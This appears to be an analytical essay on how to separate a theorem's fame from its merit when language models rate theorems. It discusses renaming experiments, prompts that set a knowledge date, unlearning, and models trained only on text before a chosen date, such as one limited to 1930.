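| Theorems | Original | Renamed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 8.1 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
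| Obscure | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

After renaming, ratings fell by 2.1 points for the famous theorems and by 0.7 for the obscure ones. The obscure theorems had no reputation to lose, so the drop for the famous theorems can't all be attributed to recognition. The famous theorems fell by 2.1 − 0.7 = 1.4 points more than the obscure ones.

This excess is smaller than the full effect of recognition if the judge still recognizes some of the renamed theorems. Suppose recognizing a theorem adds b points to its rating and new names cost c points. The judge recognizes a share r of the famous originals and a share s of their renamed versions, but none of the obscure theorems. Then the famous theorems fall by b(r − s) + c and the obscure ones by c, so

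excess = b(r − s), and b = excess / (r − s).

If the judge recognizes all the famous originals and 40% of the renamed versions, recognition raises ratings by an average of 1.4 / (1 − 0.4), or about 2.3 points. Without recognition, the famous theorems would have averaged about 5.8. Recognition would then explain 2.3 of the 3.9 points between famous and obscure theorems, and the other 1.6 would come from importance and any other differences between the groups.

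To get this number, the experimenter has to measure recognition of both the original and renamed versions. Scores on other tasks can't replace this measurement, because a model needs to remember much less about a theorem to rate it by reputation than to reproduce its proof. Renaming could prevent a model from reproducing a memorized proof but still leave it able to recognize the theorem as Fermat's.

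### Where the estimate goes wrong

The scale's upper limit can hide most of the effect of recognition. Suppose every famous theorem deserves an 8, recognition raises its rating by 2.3 points, and a new name lowers it by 0.7. The originals would get 10.3, but the scale caps them at 9. After renaming, the 40% that the judge still recognizes also get 9, while the rest get 7.3, for an average of 7.98. The average drops by 1.02, only 0.32 more than the 0.7 attributed to the new names, so the formula gives a recognition effect of about 0.5 points instead of 2.3.

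The bottom of the scale causes the opposite error. If the obscure theorems' ratings start at 0.3, they can't fall by the full 0.7 points that they otherwise would under new names. The experimenter then subtracts too little and overestimates the effect of recognition.

Something similar may have happened in the TLA+ experiment. Some of Qwen's answers ran into a length limit, and an answer that stops halfway usually fails whatever the names are. On the 43 shorter tasks where no answer reached the limit, new names outside the training set lowered scores by 9.8 points, compared with 4.9 on all 90. That implies a drop of only about 0.4 points on the other 47 tasks, where scores may already have been too low to fall much.

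The estimate also assumes that new names lower the ratings of famous and obscure theorems by the same number of points, but they might lower them by the same proportion instead. The obscure theorems lost a sixth of their rating, from 4.2 to 3.5. If the famous ones also lost a sixth because of the names, then with readable names the same mix of recognized and unrecognized theorems would have averaged 6.0 / (5/6) = 7.2. Recognition would then explain only 8.1 − 7.2 = 0.9 points of the drop, and its effect would be 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 points instead of 2.3. If the loss is proportional, higher-rated theorems within the obscure group should lose more points than lower-rated ones, which can be checked.

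Names may also be more informative in famous theorems than in obscure ones. Le and colleagues tested how well models could summarize a program's purpose before and after its names were changed. With the original names, GPT-4o correctly described one program as a game of Minesweeper, but with new names it described the code line by line. On the benchmark that includes this program, its score for summarizing whole classes, the larger units of a program, fell from 87.3 to 58.7. On contest programs, where most names are only a letter or two long, its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. If famous theorems resemble the first set of programs and obscure ones the second, renaming will lower the ratings of famous theorems more, even if fame has no effect.

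Replacing the Legendre symbol's identifier with a random string removes information a judge needs to tell what quadratic reciprocity is about, so a low rating would be reasonable. Li avoided this problem by supplying every definition, which is feasible for a small game. Definitions in Mathlib depend on long chains of other definitions, so a full explanation could be far longer than the theorem. Matching the two groups by length and by the number and kind of names replaced would help.

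The formula also assumes that recognition adds the same number of points to every famous theorem. But the most famous theorems are probably the ones a judge still recognizes after renaming, and their reputations may raise ratings the most. Because the judge recognizes these theorems in both versions, comparing their ratings can't measure the effect of recognition. The estimate therefore applies only to theorems the judge no longer recognized after renaming.

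If renaming hides few theorems from the judge, the estimate is too imprecise to be useful. Suppose the change in rating varies across theorems with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each group has 100 theorems. The excess is then uncertain by about 0.4 points either way. If the recognition rates are exact, dividing by 0.6 gives an effect of 2.3 ± 0.7 points. If the judge still recognizes 90% of the renamed theorems, the same effect produces an excess of only 0.23 points, and dividing by 0.1 gives 2.3 ± 4.2 points. Recognition could well stay that high, since the best model could name 61% of theorems even after reformulation, which changes a statement much more than renaming does.

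A simpler version of this test would compare the judge's results with the theorems' own names hidden and visible. Gangloff already reports the hidden-name results for the Mathlib experiment, so only the run with visible names is missing. The names of obscure theorems wouldn't be neutral, though, because Mathlib names usually describe what a theorem says. Showing an obscure lemma's name may help the judge interpret the lemma, while showing fermat_little mainly identifies the theorem as famous.

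## Telling a model to forget, and training one that never knew

The easiest way to keep reputation out of a rating is to tell the judge to ignore how famous a theorem is, or to rate it as a mathematician would have done in some earlier year. Adding such an instruction takes almost no extra work, leaves the theorem unchanged and can be used with the strongest models. Two studies have tested instructions about dates in detail, but with questions about history, politics and vocabulary. Neither study included ratings of theorems or an instruction to ignore reputation.

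### Setting the date in a prompt

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, wrote three sets of questions whose answers depend on the date:

- The 675 factual questions ask directly about something that changed, such as who is president of the United States.
- The 303 semantic questions ask what a word means, such as "TikTok" in 2010.
- The 689 counterfactual questions ask about the consequences of an event without mentioning the event. For example, a model whose knowledge supposedly ends in 2018 has to say when the Tokyo Olympics will take place. It should answer 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay them to 2021.

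One of the two prompts tells the model that its memory ends on December 31 of a given year, that it must assume it learned nothing later, and that it should reply with only the answer. The other lets the model think step by step before answering, but forbids it to reason from any later event or trend, however obvious. Across DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, the instruction to forget worked on about 82.5% of the factual questions, 70.0% of the semantic ones and only 19.2% of the counterfactual ones.

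Even these figures rely on generous scoring. A factual or counterfactual answer counts as a success if it changes once the prompt sets a date. A definition counts if it moves any distance towards the older meaning, which a random rewording might do about half the time. Some counterfactual failures are debatable, but a few doubtful questions can't explain a success rate of 19%. One such question is about Nvidia's share price in 2023. The expected answer for a model placed in 2021 is "gradual growth", but a sensible forecaster could have said something else.

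Models trained to reason at length did much better on the counterfactual questions, so the failure is not common to all models. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of the questions and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, compared with 13% to 15% for DeepSeek-V3.

### Restating the date before answering

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve the instruction by having the model write a short sentence before its answer. In self-recall, the model states its own cutoff. In question-recall, it states relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. The table gives the share of counterfactual questions for which the model chose the answer that was right at the cutoff, which is a stricter test than checking whether its answer changed.

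| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction alone | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| With self-recall | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| With question-recall | 43.6% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| With self-recall, then question-recall | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Using both sentences raised success by 9 to 20 points, but every model still got at least 29% of the questions wrong. Asking for step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score. Asai and colleagues suspect that the reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff, which influence the answer. This doesn't contradict the good results for DeepSeek-R1 and o3, whose developers trained them to reason. Gpt-oss-120b, the model in the table with similar training, had almost the same score with step-by-step reasoning as without it.

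The absolute success rates are less trustworthy than the differences between prompts. With the same date instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14.4% of the counterfactual questions in Gao and colleagues' study and 56.7% in Asai and colleagues' later study. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without the instruction. This could raise the success rate by removing questions where a model already gave the older answer and had nothing to change. But the factual questions went through the same filter, and GPT-4o's success on those fell from 85.5% in the first study to 64.7% in the second, so the filter can't fully explain the difference.

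Asai and colleagues also asked Llama whether 900 named historical events had ever happened, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event. The date instruction alone worked 72.0% of the time, and adding both sentences raised this to 89.5%. However, the right answer was always "no", so a prompt that only made the model more likely to say "no" would have scored just as well. Detecting this would require questions about events from before the cutoff.

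### Why a rating resembles an indirect question

A model can answer "2021" to the Olympics question without mentioning the pandemic. Reputation can likewise raise a rating without the judge stating any later fact. Ratings are therefore more like the counterfactual questions, where the instruction to forget works worst, than the factual ones.

Ratings are also harder to check. We know what people in 2018 expected of the Tokyo Olympics, but we have no record of what a well-informed mathematician in 1930 would have thought of a theorem from 1936. If a judge lowers the theorem's rating from 9 to 7 when told that the year is 1930, it may have ignored the theorem's reputation, or it may be imitating someone who has not heard of the theorem.

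Comparing the famous theorems with obscure ones from the same period would help separate these possibilities. As in the test with renamed statements, the experimenter would subtract the average fall in the obscure theorems' ratings from that of the famous ones. A prompt can reduce the recognition confound, but even this adjusted result wouldn't show how much fame still contributes to the new ratings.

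### Removing knowledge from a trained model

Unlearning is a more drastic remedy that changes the model itself. Most methods train the model to minimize a sum of the form

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain.

The first term is low when the model no longer produces the unwanted knowledge, the second is low when it still does well on everything else, and λ sets the balance between them.

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to try to make language models forget 20 famous algorithms, including Euclid's, Dijkstra's and Strassen's. During training, a reply to a question about the target algorithm earned a reward of 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. Afterwards, three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters revealed nothing in 90% to 96% of their replies to test questions.

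The models were then tested on programming problems that required the missing algorithm. Without hints, there were 9 of the 20 algorithms that no model recovered, although the two models that reason at length had solved almost all the problems before the training. With step-by-step hints, those two recovered every algorithm at least once, so the training had not ruined their ability to program.

Zhao and colleagues warn that unlearning doesn't guarantee full removal, and the pattern of recoveries doesn't settle whether removal was complete. The two reasoning models recovered Huffman's compression algorithm in 94% and 99% of attempts, yet never recovered Moore's majority vote, which takes only a few lines of code. Huffman's idea may be easier to rediscover, or the training may only have stopped the models from mentioning it.

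A better test is to retrain the model briefly and see whether the knowledge comes back. *BLADE* (2026) introduces an unlearning method that almost eliminated leaks in one test judged by a language model. After one more training pass on the forgotten material, both this method and a leading rival did worse. That result alone doesn't show whether the knowledge had survived unlearning, because the same training would also teach the material to a model that had never seen it.

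*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by measuring recovery on held-out questions. If retraining a model on some forgotten facts brings back unrelated ones, the model must still have contained them. The study compared two unlearning methods that produced equal forgetting by the usual measure, and more of the knowledge came back with one than with the other. A good forgetting score is therefore weak evidence of removal. An experimenter could train a judge to forget the reputations of 100 theorems, retrain it on the reputations of 20, and check whether its ratings of the other 80 rise again.

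None of these studies removed a theorem's reputation from a model. Yang (2025) proposes a similar experiment on proofs in *Unlearning as Ablation* but does not run it. The experimenter would make a model forget a theorem, its paraphrases, the lemmas that lead to it and any chain of facts from which the model could reconstruct it. After testing whether any of this knowledge remained, partly by briefly retraining the model, the experimenter would have it try to prove the theorem from permitted axioms and check the result with a proof assistant.

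Yang's procedure suits a test of rediscovery better than a test of judgment. A judge needs the surrounding mathematics to see why a theorem matters, and the procedure would remove much of it. If the rating then fell, the cause could be that the model no longer knew the theorem's reputation or that it no longer understood the theorem's importance. Ideally, the procedure would remove only the praise, but textbooks often put praise and mathematics in the same sentence.

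Zhao and colleagues also tried blocking the model from writing the words in an algorithm's name, without changing its weights. Recovery rates fell by 19% to 39%. Blocking names would be easy to try on a judge that writes out its reasoning, but it would have no effect on one that replies with a single digit, as Gangloff's does.

### Models whose training text stops at a date

Several groups have trained models from scratch on text from before a chosen date, instead of removing knowledge afterwards. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It was the largest historical model they knew of in April 2026, and they planned larger ones. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained the smaller TypewriterLM, mostly on books from Harvard's library.

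Other models have more recent cutoffs, because economists want to test forecasts without hindsight. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, released versions of their model PIT-4B with cutoffs at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. *DatedGPT* (2026) covers the same years with twelve separately trained models.

The table includes scores on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science where guessing scores about 25%. The scores come from different evaluations, so small differences mean little.

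| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | end of 1930 | 35.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 27.9% |
| PIT-4B | 4 billion | yearly, 2013–2024 | 35.1% (2024) |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | yearly, 2013–2024 | 34.7% (2024) |
| Qwen3-4B, for comparison | 4 billion | none imposed | 51.6% |

Some later information gets past the historical cutoffs. Levine and colleagues report that talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, and an earlier version had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. TypewriterLM produced information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

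Luo and colleagues measured such leaks by asking models about historical events and having a modern model grade the answers. By the looser of two standards, talkie's answers showed knowledge of 0.9% of the events after its cutoff and 53.3% of those before it. The leak rate is low partly because talkie fails to recall many events even when they are in its training data. If it recalls leaked events as often as earlier ones, text about roughly 0.9% / 0.533 = 1.7% of the later events got into its training data. For the better of TypewriterLM's two chat versions, the same calculation gives about 3%.

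Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to a dating error in the library's records. The records sometimes date a periodical by the year it began, so a later volume of an old journal can pass the filter. This matters for mathematics because mathematicians publish most of their theorems in journals, many of which are old.

Training a model to follow instructions can also introduce text from after its cutoff. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to grade talkie's replies and to hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour. Kelly and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 114,000 mathematics problems, after removing those that mention events later than the cutoff. A modern solution that mentions no later events would pass that filter. DatedGPT's instruction data come from documents of the same year as the model, and *Instruction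 Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses only data from before the cutoff. A rating experiment could also use a model without instruction training and compare the probabilities it gives to different digits.

### How a model from 1930 could rate Turing's theorem

Levine and colleagues give Alan Turing's 1936 paper "On Computable Numbers" as an example of work that should be unknown to talkie. Turing proved in it that no machine can always determine, from another machine's written rules, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol. This theorem is now among the founding results of computer science, but a model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier could rate it only on its content.

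Turing's theorem about printing a symbol is a safer choice than his proof, in the same paper, that no mechanical procedure can decide whether an arbitrary formula of logic is provable. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had made the search for such a procedure prominent in 1928, so talkie may have read about its importance. Nobody could state the theorem about printing until Turing had defined his machines.

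The experiment, which nobody seems to have run, could go as follows:

1. Write the theorem and the definition of a machine in words that were in use before 1931. Luo and colleagues already have software that rejects any word missing from a given historical text.
2. Check for leaks. Turing's paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the London Mathematical Society*, which began in 1865, so it could have slipped through the dating error described above. The experimenter should search the training text and ask the model to name and complete the theorem.
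3. Pair the theorem with one from the same journal and period that later mathematicians hardly used, and rewrite both in the same style.
4. Repeat this for a few hundred pairs, and count how often the model prefers the theorem with the higher standing today.

A model trained with a 1930 cutoff can be tested on results from more than 90 years of later mathematics, whose reputations have had time to settle. A current model can be tested this way only on recent theorems, whose standing is still uncertain.

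Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same architecture, but on web text. Suppose the twin picks the more important theorem in 75% of pairs from after 1930 and talkie does so in 60%, while on pairs from before 1931 the twin scores 78% and talkie 72%. The twin then leads by 15 points on the later theorems and 6 on the earlier ones. The 9-point difference between those leads would be an estimate of how much the twin gained from training on text written after 1930.

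Fame would explain only part of that gain. The twin's training data also covers computers, which are a good reason to value Turing's theorem but which no one could have described in 1930. On the evidence available that year, a fair judge might be right to rate the theorem below its present standing.

### A clean cutoff or a capable judge

The larger problem is that these models may be too weak to judge a theorem. Levine and colleagues found that talkie did about as well as its twin on basic numeracy, but that is far from research mathematics. When they gave historical models examples of Python code and asked for new programs, the models' only correct programs were one line long or small changes to an example.

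The training text is part of the reason. Levine and colleagues estimate that models learn 30% as efficiently from text produced by conventional scanning software as from text transcribed by people, or 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning. Scanning probably damages formulas more than prose. The collection of scientific papers supplies only 0.13% of the tokens in TypewriterLM's training text. Talkie's text is mostly English, although much of the important mathematics before 1931 was written in German or French.

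A good result from such a model would be stronger evidence than a bad one. If talkie picked the more important theorem in 65% of several hundred pairs, and the leak checks found no leaks, fame could not explain the result. A score of 50% could mean only that talkie doesn't understand the statements. Success on theorems from before 1931 wouldn't show that it does, because it may have read about their reputations.

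The recent cutoffs are a better compromise, but not a full solution. Kelly and colleagues conclude that removing hindsight reduces performance very little, but their own table is less favourable. PIT-4B averages 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and language, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 model of the same size and 58.5% for a Gemma 3 model a quarter as large. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) mentions commercial date-limited models with more than 500 billion parameters, built for testing investment strategies. They might make much better judges, but the description includes no test of their mathematics.

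Yearly models would at least let an experimenter track a theorem's rating as the theorem becomes famous. The experimenter could choose a theorem from 2017 that became famous in 2018 and ask each model from 2013 to 2024 to rate the same statement. If the rating rises from 4.0 to 5.5 after 2018, while the ratings of obscure theorems from 2017 rise by only 0.2, text written about the famous theorem probably added about 1.3 points. Some of that text explains the theorem, so the increase could reflect better understanding as well as fame.

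Filtering text by content instead of date could preserve more mathematical ability. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, did this on a small scale to see whether a model could discover zero. They turned most numbers in a collection of web text into words, discarded any document that still contained mathematical symbols, and trained a model with 124 million parameters on the rest. They then taught it sums in which zero appeared only as the last digit of an answer such as 10. The model failed on new problems such as 3 − 3, but 64 examples involving zero raised its accuracy above 60%.

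That experiment tests whether a small model can extend arithmetic, which has little bearing on whether a large one can recognize a good theorem. But the same approach could remove passages that praise or rank theorems from the training data and keep the statements and proofs, including recent ones. Nobody has yet trained a judge this way. Such a judge would know modern mathematics but much less about which parts are famous, though it could still infer some of a theorem's fame from how often other proofs use it.
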